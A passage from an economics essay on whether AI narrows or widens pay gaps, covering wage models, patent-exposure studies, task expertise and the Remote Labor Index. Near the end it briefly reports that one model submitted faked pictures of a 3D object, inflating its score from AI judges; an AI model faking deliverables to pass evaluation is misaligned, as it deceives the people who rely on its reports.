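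Althoff and Reichardt estimated these losses from the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. They then used language models to assess how AI could affect each of 19,530 tasks if progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers about a quarter of their time, can do 22 per cent of tasks alone and most often lowers a skill requirement by one step.

The authors measure inequality by the 90–10 ratio, which divides the pay of someone who earns more than 90 per cent of workers by the pay of someone who earns more than 10 per cent. In the moderate scenario it falls by 24 per cent, from about 3.0 to 2.2, while average wages rise by 28 per cent. The ratio falls by 13 per cent with slow progress and 33 per cent with rapid progress. Running each effect alone shows where the results come from:

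| Moderate scenario | Average wages | Gap between high and low pay |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | +22% | Little change |
| Automation only | +8% | Little change |
| Simplification only | −3% | Narrows strongly |
| All three | +28% | 90–10 ratio falls 24% |

In the model, inequality would rise slightly without simplification. Simplification narrows pay within occupations, because weaker workers catch up. It also narrows pay between occupations, because more people can enter the demanding ones, which raises output there and lowers its price. Engineering and architecture, for example, gain workers while their average pay falls relative to other occupations. Simplification slightly lowers wages overall, because workers learn by doing tasks that stretch them and it leaves them fewer of those tasks.

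Automation by itself sharply reduces telemarketers' employment in the economic model but hardly changes their relative wages. Their employment falls because AI can do all 12 of their tasks, according to ratings by language models. Automation can also lower the skill an occupation needs if machines take over its hardest tasks, which is how Autor and Thompson explain why inventory clerks grew in number as their pay fell.

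Freund and Mann also find that low earners gain more from AI than high earners, though their model has no separate simplification effect. In their model, the gap narrows because work shifts towards the remaining tasks, which lowers the return to analytical skill and raises the return to social skill.

### What the 24 per cent rests on

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, simplification accounts for nearly all the narrowing of the gap between workers, and its estimated size comes from language models' ratings. For tasks in economists' jobs, Althoff and Reichardt compared the ratings of required skill with the average of two human experts' ratings and found a correlation of 0.70. They also found that, since late 2022, American job advertisements have required less specialised expertise in occupations with more predicted simplification, relative to other occupations. Employers therefore seem to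 be lowering their requirements, but this doesn't show that they are paying weaker workers more.

The model assumes the link between output and pay. Employers compete for workers, so each wage equals what the worker adds to output after the cost of the machines. Nobody is unemployed, and people whose work disappears move to another occupation, a move equivalent to a 29 per cent loss of wages. The model leaves out income from capital and the creation of new kinds of task.

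The main results also assume that everyone can adopt AI for free. When Althoff and Reichardt add an adoption cost based on American surveys from 2024, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 per cent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent. Most of the gain at the bottom then comes with losses higher up. Their main estimate of the rise in average wages has also changed, from 24 per cent in the November 2025 draft to 28 per cent in June 2026.

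The model's biggest weakness for judging whether a few workers take most of the earnings is that it understates the share going to the top. The best-paid 1 per cent of workers receive 2 per cent of all wages in the model but 5 per cent in the survey. The 90–10 ratio also ignores everyone above the 90th percentile, so it could fall across the economy even if one illustrator took half of all the money spent on illustration.

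### Advertised pay in Beijing

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, found signs of downward pressure on the pay of the most educated workers. They sorted 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 by neighbourhood and had five language models rate how exposed each occupation was to generative AI. They based each neighbourhood's exposure score on the jobs advertised there in 2018, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They compared how pay changed after 2022 in more and less exposed neighbourhoods, using data on 1,383 neighbourhoods from 2020 onwards.

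For each standard deviation of exposure, advertised pay fell by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed neighbourhoods. Allowing for the government's crackdown on technology companies, the pandemic and the property slump barely changed the estimate. The drop was about 17.5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, though the 2024 figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Pay held fairly steady in the least exposed neighbourhoods, so the gap narrowed mainly because pay fell at the top.

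The link with education is weaker. Over the whole period, exposure went with higher pay where employers asked for little schooling and lower pay where they wanted a master's degree or more. He and colleagues suggest that AI made skilled tasks easier while graduates kept crowding into the same fields. But when they tested whether pay fell more after ChatGPT where education was higher, the result had the expected sign but was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). A second method of estimating the overall fall failed its check that neighbourhoods had followed similar trends beforehand.

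Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so part of the fall may have had other causes. The advertisements show only what employers in one city offer new recruits, and existing staff may earn something different. Neighbourhood averages also can't show whether the pay gap between a firm's best and worst programmers has narrowed.

### Equal output and unequal pay

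The main objection to the levelling view is that workers can produce work of nearly the same quality and still earn very different amounts. One reason is that buyers may still choose the best. In the example of the two carvers, a tool that raised the quality of the weaker carver's pieces from 9 to 9.5 brought that carver no sales, because the better carver could make a copy for every buyer.

This objection is much weaker where each piece takes time. If both carvers work by hand and have more buyers than they can serve, the same improvement raises the weaker carver's earnings from 900 to 950, while the better carver still earns 1,000.

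The owners of the tool may also keep the gain. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, the Australian economist and politician Leigh (2026) accepts that AI could narrow wage gaps but expects it to widen the gap between people who live on wages and people who own capital. He notes that factories bought their own electrical machinery, whereas many businesses now get AI from a few outside suppliers.

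In the example of the expert and the beginner, after prices have fallen by a quarter, the beginner earns 45 a day without the tool and 67.5 with it, so a supplier with no rivals could charge almost 22.5 a day for it. The beginner would keep about 45 and the expert would earn 75. Although the beginner would now produce nine-tenths as much as the expert, the expert would again earn about 1.7 times as much, and both would earn a quarter less than before the tool arrived.

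The best reply is that if several suppliers sell similar tools, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them, and the beginner keeps most of the gain. Employers could also take the gain by continuing to pay beginners the old wage, unless rivals with the same tool bid for them. Such bidding is more likely when anyone can buy the tool than when a firm has trained it on the work of its own best staff, as with the customer-support assistant that Leigh describes. A beginner who leaves such a firm also loses access to the tool.

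Competition among employers and suppliers doesn't settle Leigh's wider point about wages and capital. Althoff and Reichardt say that AI is cheap to start using, which may help small businesses compete with large ones, but expensive to develop, which may concentrate ownership in a few firms.

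## The argument that even the best craft workers lose

A levelling tool lowers experts' pay by helping beginners catch up, but the experts remain at least as good as the beginners. A harsher view is that the people who are best at the old method lose the most when the method changes. Their skill is no longer useful, and their high pay gives employers a reason to replace it. The gains go to newcomers who learned the new method from the start, the owners of the machines, and buyers, who pay less.

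### Skill tied to one generation of technology

Much of a master craft worker's knowledge is about particular tools. Economists call this vintage-specific human capital, meaning skill that pays only while one generation of technology is in use.

Suppose two draughtsmen draw plans by hand. One has twenty years of experience and earns 100 a day, and the other has two years of experience and earns 60. Design software then makes plans so much cheaper that employers want four people instead of two. They pay 70 a day to anyone who can use the software passably and 90 to people who trained on it at college. Both draughtsmen learn to use it passably, and two graduates join them.

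| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 100 | 70 |
| Junior | 60 | 70 |
| Each graduate | – | 90 |
| Average pay in the craft | 80 | 80 |
| Total pay in the craft | 160 | 320 |

The master earns 30 per cent less, but the craft would look healthy in wage statistics because average pay is the same and total pay has doubled.

The master could retrain. A year at college would cost 70 a day in lost pay and add 20 a day afterwards, so even with no fees it would take three and a half years of work to pay for itself. A draughtsman three years from retirement would lose money by retraining. The master could also keep drawing by hand, but customers who can get a plan from the software users won't pay the old price.

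How much a master loses depends on how much of their skill is tied to the old tool. Once nobody buys hand-drawn plans, skill with a pen is worth little, but the ability to tell which staircase will feel cramped is as useful as before. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, in which judgment determines who pulls ahead, assumes that the important skill is still useful after the tools change.

### High pay as a reason to automate

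High wages encourage firms to automate, as when the high pay of handloom weavers spurred the development of the power loom. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) models this effect. In the model, some jobs carry a wage premium, for example because of union contracts or licensing rules. When a new machine could do many jobs, firms gain most by using it where the premium is highest.

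Suppose a union contract pays glass cutters 15 a piece. An ordinary cutter makes one piece an hour and a master makes two, so they earn 15 and 30 an hour. A machine can make a piece for 12. No firm would want the machine if the rate were 10, but at 15 it saves 3 a piece. If the cutters accept 12 a piece to match the machine, the ordinary cutter earns 12 an hour and the master 24, each a fifth less than before.

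The master's higher hourly pay gives the firm no extra reason to automate, because the master costs it no more per piece than anyone else. A high premium therefore explains why firms automate a well-paid craft, but not why its masters lose more than their colleagues. That depends on what they can earn elsewhere. If other work pays everyone 10 an hour, the ordinary cutter's pay falls from 15 to 10, a loss of a third, while the master's falls from 30 to 10, a loss of two thirds. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a more productive worker is more productive everywhere, in which case the master would earn 20 outside the craft and also lose a third.

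Automation of this kind can be wasteful. An ordinary cutter is paid 15 for an hour that is worth 10 in other work, and the machine uses 12 worth of resources to replace that hour. The firm saves 3 and the cutter loses 5. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that losses like this cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016.

To look for lost premiums, they divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country. They estimated what share of each group's tasks machines and software had taken over, then compared how pay changed at different points in each group's pay ranking. For every ten percentage points of tasks lost, pay in the lower 40 per cent of the ranking fell by about 16 per cent relative to less exposed groups. Between the 70th and 90th percentiles it fell by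 25 to 30 per cent. At the 99th percentile it fell by about as much as in the lower 40 per cent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the extra fall in the upper part to the loss of jobs that paid a premium. They estimate that automation moved people out of jobs with an average premium of about 35 per cent. The loss of these premiums accounts for a fifth of the relative decline in pay among exposed groups, and weaker demand for their work accounts for the rest.

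The result fits the view that automation targets well-paid workers, but it is weak evidence about masters. A group such as white men in their forties with a high-school education includes both printers and shop assistants, so a whole craft, not just its masters, could be in the upper part of the group's pay range. The figures also compare pay rankings in two different years rather than following individual workers. And Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude from their premium any extra pay for specialised skill, which is the main reason a master craftsman earns more.

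Baksy (2024), in *Technology Adoption and the Slowdown in Skilled Labor Demand*, applies similar reasoning to skill. The pay gap between college-educated and other American workers grew by almost 20 percentage points from 1980 to 2000 but by only 6 from 2000 to 2019, although the equipment expected to favour educated workers kept getting cheaper. In Baksy's model, cheap equipment first raises demand for skilled workers. As they become expensive, firms pay the upfront cost of switching to software that does some of their tasks, and demand for them grows more slowly. Without this switching, the gap in the model would have been 8 percentage points higher in 2019.

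Baksy tests the idea on accountants, whose pay grew more slowly in places where more businesses had adopted accounting software. UCLA Anderson Review describes research that similarly found accounting graduates' pay lagging behind finance graduates' where firms invested in software. Kim's *Business Software Adoption Through the Lens of Directed Technological Change* offers some evidence on why firms adopt software, finding that private firms adopt more of it where business and finance staff earn more. Kim confirms this using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the reporting rules for public companies and affected the market for accountants more in some states than in others. But Kim also finds that the software freed accountants for operational and strategic work, which could have made the best of them more valuable. All three studies treat accountants as a group, so they can't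 show whether the best did better or worse than the rest.

### Patents matched to job tasks

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023, revised November 2025) come closer to an answer in *Technology and Labor Displacement* because they follow individual workers and know how each one's pay compared with that of colleagues. They had the language model GPT-4 sort the tasks in a US government dictionary of occupations into routine ones, about 62 per cent of the total, and non-routine ones. They then identified breakthrough patents, the 10 per cent that differed most from earlier patents and most resembled later ones. Finally, they compared the wording of each breakthrough with the routine and non-routine tasks of every occupation, and counted only the closest fifth of the matches.

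They call a technology labour-saving for an occupation if it resembles the occupation's routine tasks, and labour-augmenting if it resembles the non-routine ones. The same invention can be both, as with a process for copying DNA that was labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians. Many patents of the 1990s were labour-saving for order clerks because they covered the automatic handling of purchases, and the clerks' hourly pay later fell by about 20 per cent relative to that of other clerks.

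Since the patents came from different industries at different times, people in the same occupation were exposed to different degrees. Kogan and colleagues linked this exposure to Social Security earnings records for 1978 to 2016, which cover people even after they change employer or occupation. They compared workers of similar age and past pay but different exposure, and they report the effect of moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile.

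Over ten years, labour-saving technology reduced an occupation's employment by 3.9 per cent and its total pay by 4.6 per cent. Labour-augmenting technology raised them by 8.3 and 9.1 per cent respectively. Average pay barely changed in either case.

Individual records show a worse outcome for incumbents, the people already in the occupation. Over five years, labour-saving technology reduced their earnings by 2.1 per cent. Labour-augmenting technology reduced them by 1.3 per cent, while newcomers earned 4.1 per cent more than similar incumbents had earned before. The occupation's average hides this difference because it combines the two groups, as in the draughtsmen's office. The estimate for newcomers is less certain because it comes from only 57,500 observations, against 1.2 million for incumbents, and because people choose which occupations to enter.

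Workers' positions in the pay ranking of their own occupation and industry made a large difference for one kind of technology and hardly any for the other:

| Pay rank among colleagues | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| Second quarter | −1.7% | −0.9% |
| Third quarter | −2.1% | −1.1% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | −2.3% | −2.0% |
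| Top 5 per cent | −2.6% | −4.6% |

The small differences in the labour-saving column could be due to chance. In the labour-augmenting column, the losses in the lower half are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the top group's loss is clear. The pattern by age is similar. Labour-augmenting technology did not reduce the earnings of workers aged 25 to 35, but it reduced those of workers over 35 by about 1.7 per cent. Labour-saving technology reduced earnings at every age.

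Automation in the strict sense is closest to labour-saving technology. With that technology, the best workers lost about as much as everyone else, like the glass cutters who match the machine's price. The claim that the best workers lose the most holds for new tools that help with the difficult part of a job and increase employment in it. An earlier version of the study, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021), used one measure for all technology and found losses at both the bottom and the top of the pay scale.

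Swedish evidence fits the labour-saving half of this argument better than the other half. Edin and colleagues studied shrinking occupations and found that the lowest-paid workers in them lost the most. Kogan and colleagues do not find that lower-paid workers lost more earnings, but they do find that labour-saving technology raised the risk of job loss slightly more for the lowest-paid quarter (1.4 percentage points) than for the top 5 per cent (0.9 points).

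Even the largest of these effects is modest. A top worker who earned three times as much as a colleague in the lowest quarter would earn about 2.9 times as much after five years of high exposure to labour-augmenting technology. But the losses seem to last, since the average effects are slightly larger over ten years than over five.

Kogan and colleagues also found that in industries with one standard deviation more exposure to both kinds of technology, labour costs per unit of output fell by about 6 per cent over five years, which could allow lower prices or higher profits. Labour-saving technology also reduced the share of the industry's income that went to workers. But setting aside the direct effect on each person's own tasks, workers' earnings in such industries rose by about 2.5 per cent, which could offset much of the direct loss for an average worker.

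### Why the best-paid lost more

Most of the top group's loss came from job loss. Kogan and colleagues count a job as lost if the worker changes employer within five years and has earnings growth in the bottom fifth for that year. About 17 per cent of all workers met this definition, and their earnings fell by about 60 per cent on average. For the top 5 per cent of earners, high exposure to labour-augmenting technology raised the chance of job loss by 3.8 percentage points, and this increase accounts for almost three quarters of their average loss. So out of 100 such workers, about four more lost their jobs and most of their income, while the other 96 lost about 1 per cent on average.

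To explain why the best-paid were at greater risk, Kogan and colleagues add skill loss to their model. Each new technology slightly reduces every incumbent's skill at non-routine tasks. It also gives some incumbents a new skill level, drawn at random from the range in their occupation, so those at the top will almost certainly end up with less skill and those at the bottom with more. With this change, the model produces a loss of 3.0 per cent for the top 5 per cent, which leaves about a third of the actual loss unexplained.

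Part of the remainder may be a pay premium tied to the employer. The top 5 per cent worked at firms with about 45 per cent higher output per worker than the firms that employed the lowest quarter, and people who lose a job at a high-paying firm lose that premium. When Kogan and colleagues ranked workers after subtracting the average pay at their firm, the top group's loss fell from 4.6 to 3.6 per cent. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from something about the workers themselves.

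The same data do not support the idea that inventors target workers who are becoming expensive. Pay growth in an occupation did not predict how many labour-saving patents would match its tasks two to five years later. Kogan and colleagues note that other researchers, using a narrower measure and European data, did find a link between wages and automation patents. Their test does not contradict Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument, which is about which machines firms buy once inventors have made them.

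### What the figures can hide at the very top

The best-paid workers can lose on average while a few of them gain enormously. Suppose 100 top workers earn 100 each, then 95 of them lose a tenth of their pay and five triple theirs. The group's total pay rises from 10,000 to 10,050, and the five stars' share of it rises from 5 to 15 per cent. Kogan and colleagues average the changes in the logarithm of pay, which gives a halving the same weight as a doubling. The group's average loss on that measure would be about 4.5 per cent, almost exactly the loss they found for the top 5 per cent.

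Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but its methods would make it hard to see. The highest group in the ranking is the top 5 per cent of an occupation within an industry, so the top 1 per cent don't appear separately. Kogan and colleagues also cap the most extreme 1 per cent of growth rates, which keeps errors and outliers from distorting the averages but would also shrink a star's measured gain.

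The earnings records cover wages that employers report to the tax authorities for people aged 25 to 55, and leave out profits from a worker's own business. An illustrator who left a studio and grew rich selling prints under her own name would appear to have stopped earning, and after three years she would count as long-term unemployed. The omission matters most in crafts where the most successful people work for themselves, which are also the crafts where one person is most likely to serve a huge market.

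Other work by some of the same economists gives a reason to expect some winners. *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) found that the earnings of top workers rose significantly in industries with more innovation. According to the researchers' slides on that work, innovation by a worker's own firm raised average pay and innovation by its competitors reduced it. Most of the gains and losses went to a minority of workers, and both were larger for the higher-paid. A master's earnings may therefore depend a good deal on whether his own employer or a rival introduces the new method. Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that the 99th percentile escaped the extra loss also suggests that the best workers may fare better, although their percentiles rank people across many occupations.

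Kogan and colleagues' measure of exposure uses patents only up to 2007, so none of this evidence covers generative AI. In Brookings' *Technology and labor markets past present and future*, three of the same economists and Huben Liu predict that AI, by replacing mainly cognitive tasks, will shift demand towards occupations with lower pay and less education. Their forecast is about occupations, and the best workers in a losing occupation could still do well. Early data on AI and age don't fit the earlier pattern. Public Accountant's *Why AI loves experienced accountants* (2025) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and his colleagues found that jobs for young workers were disappearing in exposed fields such as accounting, while employment of older, experienced workers there was growing.

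## Whether machines take the easy part of the work or the hard part

The rival views rest on different assumptions about which tasks machines take over. If a machine roughs out the wood and leaves the detail to people, good carvers may gain. If it carves the detail, people who could only rough out a block can enter the trade, and skill at detail is no longer scarce. Autor and Thompson put both cases into one model and tested it on four decades of data on American jobs.

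### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980 accounting clerks, a group that includes bookkeepers, recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock, recorded it and worked out prices. Much of the work in both jobs followed fixed rules, and computers took over a good deal of it. The two jobs then changed in opposite ways, although most economic theories would predict similar effects from such similar automation. Pay in the table is in constant dollars.

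| | Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained after computerisation. Accounting clerks no longer did basic bookkeeping and were left with the problems that need specialised knowledge. Computers also took over inventory clerks' calculations, but the clerks still did the counting, stocking and weighing, which most adults can do.

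Average pay across all jobs rose by about a quarter over the same years, so relative to other workers, bookkeepers gained only about a tenth and inventory clerks lost almost a third. Bookkeepers' combined pay for an hour of work fell slightly, from roughly $21 million in 1980 to $20 million in 2018, and about a third fewer people shared it.

### The hardest task left

In the model, every task has a place on a single scale of expertise. A worker can do all the tasks up to their own level and none above it. Each job also includes generic tasks, such as packing boxes, which anyone can do and machines never take over. A worker has to do every task in the job that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can hold the job.

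Suppose making a cabinet involves four tasks, listed from easiest to hardest: packing, sanding, cutting joints and matching veneer. Each takes a quarter of a day. Thirty people can match veneer. Each makes one cabinet a day, and cabinets sell for 200. A machine costs 10 per cabinet for each task it does, and buyers want four times as many cabinets if the price halves. People who can cut joints can earn 150 a day elsewhere, and anyone can earn 100 in ordinary work.

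| Tasks done by machine | Hardest task left | Price of a cabinet | Workers | Daily pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Veneer | 200 | 30 | 200 |
| Sanding | Veneer | 173 | 30 | 218 |
| Sanding and joints | Veneer | 141 | 30 | 243 |
| Sanding, joints and veneer | Packing | 55 | 99 | 100 |
| Veneer only | Joints | 123 | 60 | 150 |

While machines take over the easier tasks, the same thirty people make more cabinets, and the price falls by less than output rises, so their pay goes up. Once a machine can match veneer as well, anyone can do the remaining work, and newcomers enter until the job pays no more than ordinary work. In the model, skill at a task has no value in any job once a machine can do that task. If a machine takes over veneer matching first, joint cutters enter the trade, the workforce doubles and pay falls by a quarter. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the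 value of labor*, Neil Thompson gives the taxi trade as an example of this last case, because satellite navigation lowered pay and brought in many more drivers.

The pay rise depends on buyers wanting many more cabinets when the price falls. If they wanted thirty a day at any price, a sanding machine would leave work for only 22 or 23 of the thirty people, and competition for those jobs would push pay down. Autor and Thompson rule this case out by assumption, though they accept that saturated demand is another plausible reason why the number of accounting clerks fell.

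The example also shows a gap between Autor and Thompson's model and the explanation they draw from it. Removing the easy tasks leaves the number of cabinetmakers at thirty, because the hardest task hasn't changed and the same people qualify. In the model, such a craft shrinks only relative to jobs that machines have opened up. In their analysis of the data, however, they argue that losing easy tasks reduces the number of people who qualify. They measure the average expertise of a job's tasks, whereas entry in the model depends on the expertise the hardest task requires.

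### Rare words as a sign of expertise

Testing the model required a measure of how much expertise each task takes. Specialists name things that they often deal with and others seldom meet, as economists do with "elasticity". A task therefore counts as more expert if its description uses rare words, especially words that appear in only one field. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing about law, medicine and literature, so a reader can infer little about the field from it.

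The word counts come from 60,000 samples of school and college reading. On a scale of how common words are, "color" scores 61 and "luminance" scores 30.5, which means "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. A task's score is the average for its words, and a job's score is the average for its tasks. Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that nine-year-olds know, because words such as "mop" are rare in print but don't take expertise to understand.

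The measure is crude, but it tracks pay. Jobs that scored one standard deviation higher paid roughly 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018. The measure works badly for managers, whose official task descriptions are full of vague phrases like "improve efficiency". Among managers, jobs with higher scores paid slightly less.

Autor and Thompson then identified the tasks each job had lost or gained. They compared the US Department of Labor's 1977 dictionary of occupations with its 2018 online database, which described the same jobs in different words. They used a language model to place every description in a space where similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close neighbour in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close neighbour in 1977.

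Proofreaders, for example, lost the task "Places proof and copy side by side on reading board", which scored far below the rest of their work, so their average expertise rose. Dispatchers lost the rerouting of telegraph and undersea cable circuits, which scored far above the rest of theirs, and their average fell. In general, removing tasks changes a job's average by

share of tasks removed × (old average − average of the removed tasks).

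File clerks lost 13 per cent of their tasks, including punching data onto cards. The lost tasks had an average expertise score of −1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the whole job, so losing them raised the job's average by 0.23 (13 per cent of the 1.77 gap). Clerks then began typing data into computers, and that task's low score reduced the average by 0.28. The job ended up requiring slightly less expertise than before, even though machines had removed easy work.

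### What happened to pay and employment

Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, pay rose faster and employment grew more slowly in those where expertise rose. A job whose average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation every decade would have ended the period with about 7 per cent higher pay and about 18 per cent fewer workers than a similar job whose expertise did not change. Both figures compare jobs in the same broad group with the same change in the number of tasks.

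The number of tasks matters separately from expertise. A job with 10 per cent more tasks paid about 3 per cent more and employed about 14 per cent more people. When machines take over easy tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise, which raises pay, but it also has fewer tasks, which seems to lower it. For file clerks, the two effects on pay nearly cancelled out. Autor and Thompson estimate that losing those tasks raised pay by about 3.4 per cent through higher expertise and lowered it by about 3.0 per cent through having fewer tasks. Both changes reduced employment, by about 30 per cent in total.

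The same estimates imply that removing tasks raises a job's pay only if the removed tasks score more than about 1.6 standard deviations below the job's average. This threshold is uncertain, because the estimated pay loss from having fewer tasks could be due to chance. But it suggests that a craft can lose fairly easy tasks without its pay rising.

These comparisons don't show that machines caused the changes, since a firm can also drop a task or move it to another job. Autor and Thompson therefore also tested the effect of losing routine tasks, which computers were most likely to take over. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to identify these tasks, which made up about half of all the 1977 tasks and two thirds of those that later disappeared. They then calculated how each job's average expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks, and checked whether this predicted changes in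 pay.

Compared with other jobs in the same broad group, 173 jobs stood to gain expertise and 127 stood to lose it. Pay grew faster in jobs with larger potential gains and slower in jobs with larger potential losses. Each standard deviation of potential gain was associated with about 5 per cent more pay growth per decade. So in the computer age, machines took the easy part of the work in many jobs and the hard part in many others.

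The evidence on employment is weaker. In the full set of jobs, potential gains in expertise had almost no relation to employment. A clear negative relation appears only after leaving out four jobs that nearly vanished: telephone operators, office machine operators, lathe operators and textile machine operators. Autor and Thompson say that these jobs run counter to their model, which assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. These jobs would also worry a craft worker most, because machines took over the hard tasks as well as the easy ones.

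After allowing for the other factors, changes in expertise explain only about 4 per cent of the remaining differences in pay growth between jobs.

### Average pay and the best workers

None of this measures how pay is divided within a job. The data give only one average wage per occupation per year, and the model assumes that everyone who qualifies for a job produces the same amount. The 39 per cent rise in bookkeepers' average wage supports the claim that those who remain in a craft earn more on average, but it is not evidence that the best of them gained more than the rest or took a larger share of total earnings.

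Even average pay may partly reflect changes in who held the job. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this composition effect from higher pay for the same people. They found signs of both but couldn't measure either precisely. Thompson told MIT Sloan that firms can often shrink a job of this kind by not replacing people who leave. Fewer workers lose their jobs that way, but a composition effect is still possible.

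The framework is more informative about the gap between workers when one craft contains several kinds of job. Autor and Thompson point out in their essay that the same task can be an easy part of one worker's job and the hardest part of another's. Writing basic code, for example, is a chore for a senior programmer but the main skill of a junior one. They expect AI that writes code to raise seniors' pay, lower starting pay, and bring in more people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill. That would widen the gap between senior and junior programmers, though the seniors could still be a large group. In early American data, jobs for young workers in exposed fields are disappearing, which fits poorly with the prediction of more entrants.

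### Why a firm might redraw the job

Autor and Thompson take the contents of each job as given. But if a cabinetmaker earning 243 a day spends half of it packing, the employer has a reason to hire someone cheaper to pack. In Gans's 2026 model, firms decide which tasks to combine in a job. Keeping an easy task in an expert's job uses up expensive time, while giving it to someone else means that person has to work out what the expert has already done. Firms divide the work at the point where these two costs balance.

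In this model a job's wage is the price of its most expert task. As long as the price of each level of expertise stays the same, pay changes only when the most expert task changes. Removing the sanding would therefore not by itself raise the veneer worker's pay. Pay rises in the table because buyers pay more for each day of veneer work, which is a change in the price of that expertise.

Gans finds that a machine with standard connections, which anyone can feed and collect from, tends to split a job in two, but a machine that works well only for someone who knows the project tends to widen the job, at least for jobs in the middle of the scale. AI can also change jobs without doing any of their tasks, by making it easier for workers to pick up where a colleague left off. Lists of tasks are therefore an uncertain guide to automation, because a task that disappears from one job may have moved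 to another person's job instead of being automated.

### How far up the scale machines now reach

AI can do some of the work that earlier software left to human judgment, so the tasks that people kept between 1980 and 2018 may not be the ones they keep now. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of what AI can now do. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The projects range from architecture and product design to video animation, and include a good deal of craft work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some cost more than $10,000.

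An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, together worth 1.2 per cent of the total value.

The highest score on the index in July 2026 was 16.1 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 41.3 per cent, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That was more than double the 17.9 per cent scored by its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

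Part of the progress comes from how people set up the agents. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, a second AI checked each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, not far below the median price people had charged.

The index doesn't show machines progressing steadily from easy work to hard. In 2025 agents matched professionals on some logos, sound effects and written reports, but they also delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 18 per cent of their deliveries contained corrupted files. A beginner would avoid most of these mistakes but might not be able to design the logo. According to 新智元, the July results also showed that the time a person needs for a project didn't predict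 whether AI could do it, although it does in programming.

Any model that puts people and machines on the same scale of difficulty has a problem, because AI can do some tasks people find hard while failing at some they find easy. If AI can draw the logo and a person has to check that the files open, the machine has taken the hard part, and Autor and Thompson's model would predict more entrants and lower pay. As AI stops making simple mistakes, that checking is no longer needed, and no task remains for the newcomers either.

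The index leaves out some work that may be harder to automate. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve working with the client or a team, and chose briefs that already contained everything needed to do the job. A designer who spends half the week finding out what a client wants would keep that half even if AI passed every test in the index. AI also has difficulty judging the results. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, they gave one model almost three times the score that human judges did. The model had submitted faked pictures of a 3D object, and a judge could detect this only by opening the object itself.

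### How long a premium can last

In Autor and Thompson's model, machines take over tasks that need little expertise first and then those that need more, as the power loom did when it moved from coarse cloth towards finer cloth. Pay in a given job rises as machines approach its hardest task, then drops suddenly when they reach it. Cabinetmakers' pay peaks at 243 a day, just before it falls to 100. Rising pay therefore doesn't show that a craft is safe.

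In the model, the gains also go to fewer workers as automation advances. Workers are spread evenly along the scale, so the share with scarce expertise falls from 70 per cent when machines have covered the lowest 30 per cent of the scale to 30 per cent when they have covered the lowest 70 per cent. Each advance raises the earnings of workers whose expertise is still scarce, but it also shrinks that group, and those who drop out had been gaining until then.

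Autor and Thompson recall a similar sequence in chess and Go, where teams of people and machines briefly beat either alone, until better programs made the human partner useless. They think customer service may be going the same way. Automation can also take the hard part of a job first and the easy part later. Amazon's inventory systems took over much of the thinking in warehouse work, and its robots may now take over the lifting, which would leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

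The main reason for optimism is that new kinds of work appear. About 60 per cent of employed Americans in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940, and Autor and Thompson see no reason to think the supply of new expertise is running out. They add that new work usually benefits different people, since few displaced factory workers became programmers. Mazeika and colleagues are less confident that the pattern will continue. They argue that a calculator couldn't do the jobs that displaced workers moved into, but an AI with general skills might learn the new work as well.

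Expertise in a craft takes years to acquire, but machines rose from almost nothing to two fifths on this index in about thirteen months. Young people who expect the hardest task to be automated next have little reason to spend a decade learning it. If many of them don't learn it, the existing masters will be scarcer and better paid until that task is automated too.

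## Whether the best workers stay ahead at the tasks that remain

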